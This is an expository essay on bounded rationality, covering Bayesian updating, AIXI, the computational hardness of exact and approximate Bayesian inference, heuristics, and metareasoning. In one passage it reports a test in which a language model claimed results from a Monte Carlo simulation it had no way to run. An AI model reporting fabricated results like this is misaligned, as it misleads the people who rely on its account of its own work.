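# Resource-bounded intelligence: explicit probability, heuristics, and modelling agents as optimisers

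## The ideal Bayesian agent and the agent with limited computation

Bounded rationality is the study of how people, animals, firms and machines form beliefs and make choices when information, time and computing power are scarce. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all work on it, and most of them define their position by how far it departs from the ideal Bayesian agent. This agent assigns a probability to everything that might happen, updates those probabilities correctly whenever evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best expected outcome. No physical agent can do this in general.

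### Credence, Bayes' rule and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a credence of about 0.8 that the 37 bus goes to Waverley. The number measures someone's confidence rather than a frequency, since the 37 either goes to Waverley or doesn't. Bayesians hold that rational credences obey the rules of probability, so none falls below 0 and the credences in a full set of rival possibilities add up to 1. One common defence is the coherence argument that anyone who breaks these rules will find acceptable some set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

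Bayes' rule fixes how credences change. Before any evidence arrives the agent has a prior, its credence P(H) in some hypothesis H. It also has a likelihood, P(E | H), the probability of seeing evidence E if H is true. The rule turns these into a posterior, the credence in H once E is in:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Take a compressor in a factory. One in a hundred such machines has a cracked seal, so the operator's prior is 0.01. A vibration sensor raises the alarm for 90% of cracked seals and also, wrongly, for 5% of intact ones. The alarm goes off. The posterior is

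(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 0.15

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks this operation into two steps: eliminating every possibility that the evidence excludes, then scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. For example, of 10,000 compressors, 100 have cracked seals, and 90 of those set off the alarm. The other 9,900 have intact seals, and 495 of those also set it off. Eliminating the compressors that did not set off the alarm leaves 585, of which 90, about 15%, have cracked seals. Schwarz works through a medical test with similar numbers, where the posterior is 16%, and remarks that many people, including trained physicians, expect a higher figure.

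To act on a credence, the agent also needs utilities, which are numbers for how much it values each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a new seal costs $300, running with a cracked one causes a $5,000 breakdown, and utility is minus the dollars lost. Before the alarm, continuing to run has an expected utility of 0.01 × −5,000 = −50, which is better than the −300 for replacing the seal. After the alarm, the expected utility of continuing to run is about −770, so the operator should replace the seal even though it is probably fine. Replacing it is the better choice whenever the credence that it is cracked exceeds 6%.

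An ideal Bayesian agent has unlimited computation, updates all its credences by Bayes' rule and always maximises expected utility. It would still know what it had for dinner on every day of its life, because a credence that reaches 1 through this kind of updating never falls again. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that in chess either one side has a winning strategy or both can force a draw. Schwarz points out that two ideal agents who cared only about winning would therefore end the game before the first move, either by agreeing a draw or by one of them resigning.

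### The limiting case: Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Bayes' rule doesn't specify which prior to start from. A castaway who has seen a hundred green birds can update flawlessly and still expect the next to be pink, if he landed firmly convinced that a pink bird follows a hundred green ones. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to serve for any prediction problem. His method represents the observations as a string of 0s and 1s, considers every program whose output begins with that string, and gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Simpler explanations therefore start with more credence. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a run of zeros. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros for ever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, but Neth objects that a contrived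 language reverses the order. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents the scheme as the completed Bayesian framework, with all computable hypotheses included. AIXI, an agent devised by Marcus Hutter, extends the scheme to action. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in a precise but limited sense: no other agent gets a higher average reward over all those environments, weighted by the prior, though another may well do better in a particular one.

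Neither Solomonoff's prior nor AIXI can be computed exactly, however large the computer. Computing the prior requires knowing which programs eventually print the observed string, and no general method can distinguish a program that will print it after a long delay from one that never will. A machine can add up the weights of the programs that have printed the string so far, and the total will approach the right answer, but there is no way to tell how close it is. AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can make successive guesses that are guaranteed to settle eventually on what AIXI would do, partly because a program may never be able to determine whether two actions are exactly tied. They recover convergence by accepting actions within a small margin of the best and changing how the agent values an infinite future,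 but there is still no known limit on how long convergence takes.

### Limited computation and logical omniscience

An agent has limited computation when it can carry out only so many steps before it must act, can store only so much, and can attend to only part of what it stores or senses. Psychologists have made rough estimates of these limits in people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* collects several, including George Miller's 1956 estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, later work that lowers this to perhaps four, and an experiment in which people could track about five identical objects in a field of ten. Machines have higher limits, but Genewein and colleagues list constraints that would apply even to a superintelligent system, including the speed of light, the energy that computation consumes and the difficulty of certain problems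 for any algorithm.

An agent with limited computation can run out of it even on problems that look small. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered the requirement that a person's beliefs not contradict one another. With only 140 logically independent beliefs, there are 2^140 (a 43-digit number) combinations of true and false to check. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figures, an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to go through them all, though cleverer methods often finish far sooner.

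Limits of this sort restrict what an agent can work out from evidence it already has. The Bayesian ideal implicitly assumes logical omniscience, which means that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of what it believes. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Jaakko Hintikka with first identifying the problem, in a 1962 book on the logic of knowledge. In the Bayesian setting, the assumption follows from the requirement that the credences in the possibilities add up to 1. A logical truth holds in every possibility, so it gets credence 1, however hard it is to prove.

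Schwarz offers the reader £100 for finding the prime factors of 82,717 (181 and 457) within ten seconds. Nearly everyone fails, even though the answer follows from arithmetic they already accept and they need no further evidence. Leonard Savage, who helped develop the theory of subjective probability, raised the same difficulty in 1967 with a bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, a person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes him wondering whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspecting that the attempt would end in paradox.

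This problem also arises in science. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity implies a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years, and he became more confident in the theory. On the usual reading of Bayes' rule, his credences should not have changed, because he had made no new observation and an ideal agent would have seen the connection as soon as it had the theory.

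### Simon's proposal

Herbert Simon, an economist and political scientist who later helped found artificial intelligence, wrote the subject's founding paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He set out to "replace the global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have, in the environments where they live. The classical chooser must foresee every possible outcome, rank all of them consistently, and attach a definite probability to each. Simon claimed there was no evidence that people do this in choices of any complexity. He allowed that they might do it unconsciously, but saw no reason to assume so.

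Simon's best illustration is a person selling a house. Offers arrive each day, and each morning the seller sets the lowest price she will accept. Simon showed that the ideal price for today equals what she can expect to get if the house doesn't sell today and she sets every later price optimally. She can compute it by working backwards from a final day on which she is sure to sell, provided she knows the probability distribution of offers on every day in between. Most sellers don't know those distributions. Simon also described a seller who starts with a high price and adjusts it up or down in response to the offers she receives until one meets it, "without ever making probability calculations". Accepting the first offer that meets a threshold is an example of what he later called satisficing.

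A second example is chess, where eight moves by each side from a middle-game position allow roughly 10^24 legal variations. Simon looked only for lines that led to a clearly won position, which left him fewer than 100 to examine. He tried this on just two positions, so it is weak evidence about how chess players think, but it shows how much a change of procedure can shrink a search. He also proposed treating an organism's computational limits as one more constraint to which it adapts, like its maximum running speed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, on the principle that an agent behaves correctly if its decisions are reasonable given what it knows and what it can do.

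### Explicit probability, heuristic, as-if description

Simon's two sellers face the same problem but use different methods. The first uses explicit probabilities, which are numbers that the agent itself stores and computes with as probabilities. The second uses a heuristic, a procedure that yields a belief, a choice or a next step without computing probabilities over outcomes. An agent that uses both methods to pursue its goals is a mixed agent.

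An as-if description is an observer's account of behaviour as expected-utility maximisation, without any claim about the process that produces it. Milton Friedman made the method respectable in economics in 1953. It has a sound basis in the theory, because the principle of maximising expected utility specifies which act to choose but not how the agent arrives at it. An agent can therefore satisfy the principle by habit, if the habit leads to the right act.

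Such descriptions are easy to construct. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a diner who always orders the second most expensive wine. An economist can define utilities that rank this bottle highest, and the description will match every order, but the diner's rule about price rank still causes the behaviour. If the restaurant adds a wine more expensive than all the others, the diner switches to a bottle he used to pass over, which nobody with fixed preferences among the bottles would do. The economist can then redefine the utilities to fit the new choice. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) stresses that behaviour also underdetermines the description, because we can infer preferences from choices only if we already know the beliefs, and beliefs only if we already know the preferences. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may think rain unlikely, or he may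 not mind getting wet.

A thermostat is an easy first test. It turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. It stores no probabilities, so its rule is a heuristic in the sense above. We can describe it as an agent that wants the room at about 20 degrees and believes its sensor. If a lamp warms the sensor, the heating stays off and the room goes cold. We can then keep the description only by saying that the thermostat falsely believes the room is warm and has no way of doubting it.

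A chess player's moves alone don't show whether the player uses explicit probabilities. A player who searches for clearly won positions, as Simon did, uses none. A program that estimates the chance of winning from each position, and averages those estimates over the likely replies, does use them. Both might choose the same moves. Modelling either one as maximising its chance of winning predicts its next move fairly well but its limits badly, since a true maximiser would have worked out how to play the whole game before it began.

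A weather forecaster computes with explicit probabilities when she starts with the frequency of rain in April, updates it on the morning's pressure readings using Bayes' rule, and announces a 30% chance of rain. But she is a mixed agent, because she chose April as the comparison and pressure as the evidence without calculating the probability that either choice was right. Her colleague who says "70%" out of habit, and never combines the figure with anything, is not using an explicit probability, even though the figure is a number between 0 and 1.

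### Three questions

People who argue about bounded agents tend to conflate three questions: what process runs inside the agent, what standard we should use to judge its beliefs and choices, and which model best predicts what it will do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on bounded rationality draws a related distinction between describing how people reason, advising them, and setting the standard for correct reasoning. Its example is arithmetic, where Peano's axioms are the standard for adding whole numbers. Nobody would use them to teach a child to add, and nobody thinks they describe how the child does it, but without them, or something like them, we couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one. The three questions here split description into predicting behaviour and describing the process behind it, because Friedman's method does only the first.

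Confusing the questions leads to bad arguments. The fact that people don't compute expected utilities describes their process, and doesn't by itself show that expected utility is the wrong measure of how well they chose. A maximising model can predict a firm's prices without anyone at the firm thinking in probabilities. A standard can also be correct without being a good procedure to follow. In an exercise from Schwarz, an agent can turn left, turn right, or stop to work out which turn is better. If working it out takes any effort, then for an ideal agent one of the turns is better than stopping, and the ideal agent already knows which. A limited agent doesn't know, so the calculation may be worth the effort.

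These questions affect one another. Some philosophers hold that a standard cannot apply to agents if no agent could meet it, which would make facts about process decisive. Simon distinguished how an organism should behave given its limits from how its choices look from "the mountain-top of a more complete model", but comparing two limited procedures will usually require a broader criterion that covers both. The discussion below covers process, standard and prediction in that order, starting with how much of the Bayesian calculation a finite machine can carry out.

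## Why Bayesian calculation is out of reach, and how far approximation helps

An ideal Bayesian agent needs a credence in every combination of the things it is uncertain about. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2^30 combinations. The credences must add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others, and the agent has to store 2^30 − 1 numbers, a little over a billion. Each extra variable doubles the number of combinations.

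The agent needs more than one credence per variable, because evidence about one variable should often change its credence in another. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of five medical tests for the same disease. Their results are easy to combine if the tests err independently. But if a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a patient who treats the tests as independent will overreact to several positive results. To allow for any pattern of dependence among the five tests, the patient needs 31 probabilities for people with the disease and 31 for people without it. If the tests were independent, the patient would need only five for each group.

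A Bayesian network records such dependences compactly. It is a diagram in which arrows run into each variable from its parents, the variables that directly influence it, and no path of arrows leads back to where it started. Each variable has a table that lists its probability for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no parents needs eight numbers, so 30 such variables with at most three parents each need at most 240 numbers instead of a billion.

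That solves the storage problem when most variables have few direct influences. But answering questions about a network may still take too long, even on a machine that can easily store it.

### Cooper's reduction

Suppose the agent wants the probability that the last of its 30 variables is true. The network determines this probability, but the obvious way to calculate it is to add up the probabilities of about half a billion combinations of values. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so almost certainly no method is fast on every network.

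The proof starts from satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of values to a formula's true-or-false variables makes the formula true. Cherniak's task of checking 140 beliefs for consistency is a problem of this kind. Anyone can check a proposed assignment quickly, but finding one may take a long search. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers a machine can check in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. Satisfiability is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method for it exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

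Cooper's idea was to turn any formula into a network whose probabilities determine whether the formula can be satisfied. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", which has two clauses, illustrates the construction.

1. For each variable in the formula, add a node with no parents that is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin. Here there are two coins, X and Y.
2. For each clause, add a node whose parents are the variables in that clause. Its table contains only 0s and 1s, so the node is certain to be true when the clause holds and certain to be false when it doesn't.
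3. Add a final node, A, which is true exactly when all the clause nodes are true.

The two coins have four equally likely outcomes. If x and y are both true, the second clause fails, and if both are false, the first clause fails. The other two outcomes satisfy both clauses, so A has probability 2/4. Adding a third clause, "(x or not y)", rules out the outcome where x is false and y is true, and the probability of A drops to 1/4. A fourth clause, "(not x or y)", rules out the last outcome, so the probability of A is 0 and the formula has no satisfying assignment.

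With n variables, the probability of A is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^n, so it is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A method that quickly computed the probability of A in every network would therefore also quickly solve satisfiability, and so every other problem in NP.

In step 3, a node with 400 clauses as parents would need a table with 2^400 rows, which is too many to write down. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois avoid this with a chain of smaller nodes. One node combines the first two clauses, the next combines that result with the third clause, and so on. A formula with 100 variables and 400 three-variable clauses then becomes a network of 899 nodes, none with more than three parents. Even in a network this small, computing the probability of the last node may be infeasible.

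The calculation is hard even though the network contains no observations and the agent wants only a prior probability. An exact answer would also tell the agent how many assignments satisfy the formula, and Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that computer scientists think counting solutions is much harder than finding out whether one exists.

### How far approximation helps

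An agent that can't calculate a probability exactly can settle for an approximation. Kwisthout (2016) explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that whether this works depends on how error is measured and on which probability the agent wants. Error can be measured as a distance from the true probability, such as 0.05 (additive error), or as a proportion of it, such as 10% (relative error). If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of 0.01 has a small additive error but is too high by a factor of 10,000.

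Prior probabilities are easy to estimate to within an additive error. The agent simulates the network, flipping the coins at the top and working down the arrows, and counts how often the variable it cares about comes out true. By Chebyshev's inequality, 2,000 runs are enough to get within 0.05 of the truth with 95% confidence, however large the network is. This doesn't solve satisfiability. If a formula with 100 variables has one satisfying assignment, A has a probability of 2^−100, and all 2,000 runs will almost certainly come out false, as they would if the formula had none.

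A guarantee on relative error is much more demanding, because if the true probability is zero, the estimate must be exactly zero. An estimate with any such guarantee would therefore show whether the probability of A is zero, so finding one is NP-hard even for priors. *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* (Dagum and Chavez, 1993) describes how this affects simulation. The number of runs needed for a given relative accuracy grows as the target probability shrinks and is infinite when that probability is zero. Even determining whether the number is finite is NP-hard.

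Bayes' rule requires conditional probabilities, which are hard to approximate even to within an additive error. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to estimate them with an additive error below 1/2. An agent that answers 0.5 to every question is never off by more than 1/2, so the theorem rules out any better guarantee in polynomial time. Kwisthout notes that the proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable. On a slightly stronger assumption, the result also applies to randomised methods that only have to succeed with high probability.

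An estimator of conditional probabilities whose error is always below 1/2 could also be used to solve satisfiability. Suppose the agent observes that A is true in a network built by Cooper's recipe, and uses such an estimator to find the probability that x is true given this observation. If the estimate is above 1/2, the true probability is above 0, so some satisfying assignment makes x true. If the estimate is 1/2 or less, the true probability is below 1, so some satisfying assignment makes x false. The agent fixes x accordingly, simplifies the formula and repeats the process for y. After one estimate per variable it has a complete assignment, which it can check quickly. If the assignment fails, the formula is unsatisfiable.

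Simple simulation breaks down when too few runs match the evidence. It estimates a conditional probability by running the network forwards and discarding every run that disagrees with the evidence. The compressor alarm goes off with probability 0.0585, so about one run in 17 survives. If the evidence is instead 30 independent readings, each as likely to be yes as no, the agent keeps only about one run in a billion. Detailed evidence is nearly always improbable, so this method gets slower as the agent learns more. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that moves step by step between combinations consistent with the evidence, often does far better, and scientists in many fields rely on it, but Dagum and Luby's theorem still applies to it.

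These results matter in cognitive science, where many researchers model perception, language and reasoning as Bayesian inference. They generally accept that exact inference is intractable but reply that the brain approximates it, for instance by drawing a few mental samples. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) object that this reply is mathematically unfounded. Their example is finding the most probable explanation, as when a doctor looks for the combination of conditions that best accounts for a patient's symptoms. Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest or one whose probability reaches a given threshold, however low.

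This may seem to contradict modellers' experience, because their approximation algorithms often run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that the algorithms do well on the inputs people have tried, for which the problem is tractable anyway, while the theory they are supposed to support covers every input. They propose that modellers state which restricted class of inputs the mind deals with and prove that inference is tractable for that class. Their objection that "approximation by itself cannot guarantee tractability" is compatible with brains approximating, and it is correct for Bayesian models that don't restrict their inputs.

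An approximation helps only if the agent can run it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google language model, had to infer the properties of a simulated protein without being able to execute code. The model set up the problem correctly, recognised that the sum it needed was intractable, and proposed Monte Carlo simulation instead. It then reported results from a simulation it had no way to run.

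### Choosing an action without computing the posterior

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) shows that deciding whether a posterior probability is above a threshold is in general no easier than computing the probability, even though that decision may be all an agent needs in order to act. The compressor operator, for example, only has to know whether the credence in a cracked seal is above 6%.

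In Liu's model, the decision maker faces a fixed, finite problem with known states of the world, prior probabilities, actions and utilities. The decision maker then receives a signal and has a full description of the process that produced it, a circuit that takes the state and some random bits and outputs a string. The description doesn't state the likelihoods, which are the probabilities of that string in each state. An investor may be in this position if they understand how a firm's finances, its managers' reporting choices and its auditors together produce the published accounts, but have no table of how probable these particular accounts are for a sound firm or a failing one.

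Liu proves that a polynomial-time method can pick the action with the highest expected utility for every circuit and every signal only if one action is at least as good as all the others in every state, in which case the decision maker can ignore the signal. The theorem assumes that P ≠ PP, which is a weaker assumption than P ≠ NP. The hardest problems in the class PP include deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula.

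The compressor can illustrate the proof. For any formula, a designer can build an alarm whose circuit draws a random assignment and tests whether it satisfies the formula. The designer sets how often the alarm goes off with a cracked seal and with an intact one, so that hearing it would put the operator's credence in a crack at 5% if the assignment were known to fail and 7% if it were known to succeed. The alarm is equally likely overall in both cases. The operator hears only the alarm, so the correct credence is an average of 5% and 7%, weighted by the shares of assignments that fail and succeed. It is above 6% exactly when more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula. An operator who always made the right decision about the seal would therefore be solving one of the hardest problems in PP, even though the alarm has only two states.

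This proof relies on very fine distinctions, since the credence may lie extremely close to 6%. But the problem can remain hard even for an agent that would accept a fairly good choice. Consider a decision with two states and two actions, where the right action has a payoff of 10 and the wrong one has a payoff of 4. Always taking the same action guarantees at least 40% of the best available expected payoff, whatever the signal. Liu proves that if P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee even 41% after every signal. This again holds with only two possible signals.

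The guarantee might instead apply to the average over signals. If the two states are equally likely, a fixed action earns 7 on average and a perfectly informed agent earns 10, so ignoring the signal always earns at least 70% of what an ideal Bayesian would. No polynomial-time method, even a randomised one that may occasionally fail, can guarantee more than that for every circuit. This theorem requires an assumption that is stronger than P ≠ NP but still widely believed. The security of several cryptosystems depends on closely related assumptions.

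On this average standard, however, sampling works if there aren't too many possible signals. For each state, the agent runs the circuit many times, counts how often each signal appears, and uses the frequencies as its likelihoods. In the example with payoffs of 10 and 4, Liu's bound implies that with two possible signals, about 1,040 runs per state are enough to earn 90% of the ideal Bayesian's average payoff with 95% confidence. The number of runs rises to about 142,000 with a thousand possible signals, and to about 150 billion if the signal can be any 30-bit string. The method is therefore tractable when the agent knows that the number of possible signals grows at most polynomially with the size of the circuit's description. Liu also shows, for a simple two-state problem, that such sampling can't succeed with substantially fewer runs.

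Sampling succeeds here because the agent only has to do well on average, and poor choices after rare signals have little effect on the average. The agent may have no idea what to do after a signal that never appeared in the simulations, but such a signal will seldom arrive. This reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that must choose well after every signal.

### Learners that must be computable

A computer with enough time could overcome all the obstacles so far, since it can work through any finite network or circuit. Learning from an endless stream of data is also limited by what a computable learner can achieve, however long it runs. Hilary Putnam opened the question of this limit in 1963.

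In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot considers a learner that predicts each bit in a stream of 0s and 1s before seeing it. The learner knows that some program generates the stream, but not which one. An ideal Bayesian agent can easily learn which stream it is seeing if it starts by giving every computable stream some positive credence, as Solomonoff's prior does. As the data rule out the other streams, its credence in the right one approaches 1.

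Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable learner that always makes a prediction can match this. For any such learner, we can build a stream in which each bit is the opposite of what the learner predicts after seeing the earlier bits. If it predicts 0, then 0, then 1, the stream begins 1, 1, 0. The learner gets every bit wrong, yet it should be able to handle this stream, because a program can produce it by running the learner and reversing its answers.

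Learners that sometimes compute forever without answering can do more. Suppose all possible programs are numbered, and a stream is called self-describing if it begins with k zeros followed by a 1, where program k generates the whole stream. A learner can predict 0 until the first 1 appears, count the zeros, and run program k to get the remaining bits. It makes one mistake on any self-describing stream, but on other streams the program it picks may never produce anything, so the learner never answers. Belot shows that no learner that always answers can master all the self-describing streams. The advantage of sometimes failing to answer doesn't depend on this coding trick. One learner of this kind has an error rate that shrinks towards zero on every computable stream, while any learner that always answers can do no better than chance on some of them.

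Belot proves that a Bayesian whose prior a program can compute can imitate any computable learner, including the ones that sometimes hang. The Bayesian starts with a credence of 1/2 that the next bit is 0 and simulates the other learner step by step. If the simulation predicts 0 after one step, the credence becomes 1/2 + 1/100. If it does so after two steps, the credence becomes 1/2 + 1/1,000, and each further step of delay shrinks the adjustment tenfold. A prediction of 1 lowers the credence by the same amounts. The Bayesian therefore considers the bit that the other learner predicts more likely, and if the simulation never ends, the credence stays at 1/2. This means that computable Bayesians can learn to predict any pattern that other computable learners can.

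Imitating the learner can leave the Bayesian with almost no confidence in its predictions. If the simulated learner takes a thousand steps to reach its answer, the Bayesian's credence differs from 1/2 only in the thousandth decimal place or so. Belot proves that a cleverer construction can't fix this in general. A computable Bayesian that becomes confident in its correct predictions can learn only the collections of streams that some always-answering learner could handle. A computable Bayesian that learns any other collection must, on some streams, keep returning to credences arbitrarily close to 1/2, however much data it has seen and even if it never makes another mistake.

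The learner is certain that a program generates the stream, so its prior should give the set of computable streams a probability of 1. But no computable prior that does so can learn all the self-describing streams. To learn them all, a computable Bayesian also has to give uncomputable streams some probability, despite knowing that the stream is computable.

A computable Bayesian can still become confident about a more limited collection of streams, such as those generated by a fixed list of programs that always produce the next bit. A learner may also aim only to do nearly as well as the best predictor in a fixed pool, which is what regret guarantees provide.

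### Do these results show that agents must use heuristics?

If P ≠ NP, Bayesian inference is intractable, and so is approximating it, but it doesn't follow that real agents must use heuristics.

Intractability in this sense is about the worst case. An NP-hardness proof shows that any given method will be slow or wrong on some inputs, but not how common those inputs are or whether a particular agent will ever meet one. Liu makes the same point about the decision results and adds that they concern how running time grows. An exponential method may still be quick on small problems. For example, a modern computer can add up the 2^20 combinations of 20 yes-or-no variables in a fraction of a second. A polynomial method may be too slow to use if the polynomial is large.

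Much larger problems are also tractable if they have the right structure. Suppose 30 variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. The agent can compute the probability of the second variable from that of the first, then the third from the second, and so on. Each step takes four multiplications, so the whole chain takes 116, and the agent never has to consider the billion combinations. Hidden Markov models, which describe a hidden state that changes step by step and produces observations, have a similar structure, so exact inference in them is also fast.

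Treewidth measures how far a network departs from this convenient form. It is roughly one less than the largest number of variables that the calculation has to hold in a single table when it processes them in the best order. A chain has a treewidth of 1. With a treewidth of 20, the largest table for yes-or-no variables has about two million entries, which is manageable, but with a treewidth of 100 it would have 2^101. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag (2010), in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, report that when treewidth stays below a fixed bound, the time for exact inference grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They also prove that if satisfiability takes exponential time, no algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can handle those of large treewidth in polynomial time. A specialised algorithm might still exploit some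 other regularity in particular families of these networks. Network designers often keep the number of parents small, but Cooper's networks show that this alone does not guarantee fast inference.

Randomness in the network can also make approximation easier. Cooper's construction depends on tables full of 0s and 1s, which let a network imitate a logical formula. When the tables contain no such extremes, *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives an efficient randomised method for estimating conditional probabilities with a guarantee on relative error. Huggins concludes that determinism is the main obstacle. Kwisthout points out that the number of observed variables must also be small, since otherwise the problem is NP-hard again, even for an additive error.

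The worst-case reply has limits, since nothing guarantees that the world has low treewidth. An agent can represent a complicated world with a simple network and calculate exactly, but its answers will be exact only for that network, and the tractability theorems don't bound the error that the simplification introduces. Hard cases also needn't be rare, because other agents may create them on purpose. Cryptographers design ciphers so that an eavesdropper who knows exactly how the system works still can't infer the message in a reasonable time. Liu suggests that the sender of a signal might similarly try to make useful information computationally hard to extract.

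In those hard cases, however, heuristics have no advantage. Liu's theorems apply to every fast method that takes in a signal and returns an action, whether or not it stores probabilities. A fast rule of thumb that reliably led to a good choice after every signal would solve satisfiability, just as a fast Bayesian calculation would. The diagonal argument also applies to both, since it only needs a computable learner whose predictions can be reversed. Someone who uses a heuristic can reply that it was never guaranteed to give an accurate posterior or a near-optimal choice in every case, and a Bayesian can say the same of an approximation that has no guarantee.

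Particular methods are best compared on the problems an agent actually faces, but the argument from intractability to heuristics lacks this kind of evidence. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) offers such a comparison in answer to the objection that Bayesian updating is NP-hard. It reports that approximate updating still works better than having no Bayesian model of uncertainty at all. The comparison covers only machines that learn what people want from statements that are sometimes mistaken, so it doesn't settle which method is better for other problems.

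That argument supports only a claim about guarantees. If P ≠ NP, no agent with limited computation has a method that returns accurate posteriors for every network it could write down. When no single action is best in every state, it also has no deterministic method that is sure, after every signal from every possible source, to beat the guarantee it could get by ignoring the signal. Even with unlimited time, no computable learner eventually predicts every computable stream without error. On some problems, then, the agent has to give something up. It can restrict itself to models with a tractable structure, run an approximation whose error it can't bound, or use a heuristic that involves no probabilities. The theorems don't show which option is best, since that depends on the problem and on how much computation each option requires.

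## Deciding how much to think: metareasoning and bounded optimality

An agent that can simplify its model, run a rough approximation or fall back on a heuristic has to decide which of these to do, and for how long. The oldest approach to limited computation applies decision theory to that decision. It treats a computation as an action that takes time or energy and is useful if it leads to a better choice. Reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop is called metareasoning.

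*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces the idea to 1968, a year after Savage wondered whether a theory of rational choice could account for the resources that thinking uses. Two people proposed it independently that year. One of them, the statistician I. J. Good, wanted to use it to control how a chess program searches. Good later distinguished type I rationality, which maximises expected utility as if thinking used no resources, from type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs".

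In *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987), Horvitz applied this idea to software that advises doctors. A full Bayesian analysis of a patient in intensive care may arrive too late to be useful. Horvitz therefore separated the value of the advice from the losses incurred in producing it, which include those from delay and from any difficulty the doctor has in following the machine's reasoning. The net value of further computation is the improvement in the advice minus the added losses. When time is short, a heuristic can have a higher expected value than the full analysis, even if it is sure to be suboptimal, and Horvitz concluded that scarce resources can turn "the strictest formalists into admirers of heuristics". He suggested leaving the less important dependences out of a network, switching to a coarser model as time runs out, and storing ready-made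 advice for emergencies.

### The value of a computation

Between 1988 and 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a general method for choosing computations by their expected value. A computation can improve an agent's choice only by changing its estimates of how good the available actions are. Its net value is therefore

(expected utility of the action chosen after the computation) − (expected utility of the action the agent would choose now) − (cost of the computation)

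Suppose an agent must choose between A, which it knows is worth 10, and B, which is worth 14 with probability 0.2 and 7.75 otherwise. The expected value of B is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 7.75 = 9, so an agent that acts at once takes A and gets 10. The agent can instead compute what B is worth before choosing, but doing so reduces its final result by 0.3. It will switch to B if B is worth 14 and otherwise stay with A, so its expected result before this deduction is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8, which is 0.8 better than acting at once. The computation has a net value of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the agent should think before acting. If the computation reduced the result by 1 instead, its net value would be −0.2, and the agent should take A immediately.

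The whole gain comes from the one case in five where the agent changes its mind. Suppose there is also an option C, worth either 9 or 3 with equal probability. Finding out which would remove one bit of uncertainty, compared with 0.72 bits for B, but it would be worthless because A beats C either way. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that an agent that always runs the most informative computation may get an arbitrarily small fraction of the value it could have had. Information and value coincide if the agent has to report a probability distribution and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth.

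The same reasoning limits how long an agent should think. Hay and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. In the choice between A and B, perfect information is worth 0.8. If the agent could learn about B only through small calculations that each reduce utility by 0.01, it should expect to run at most 80.

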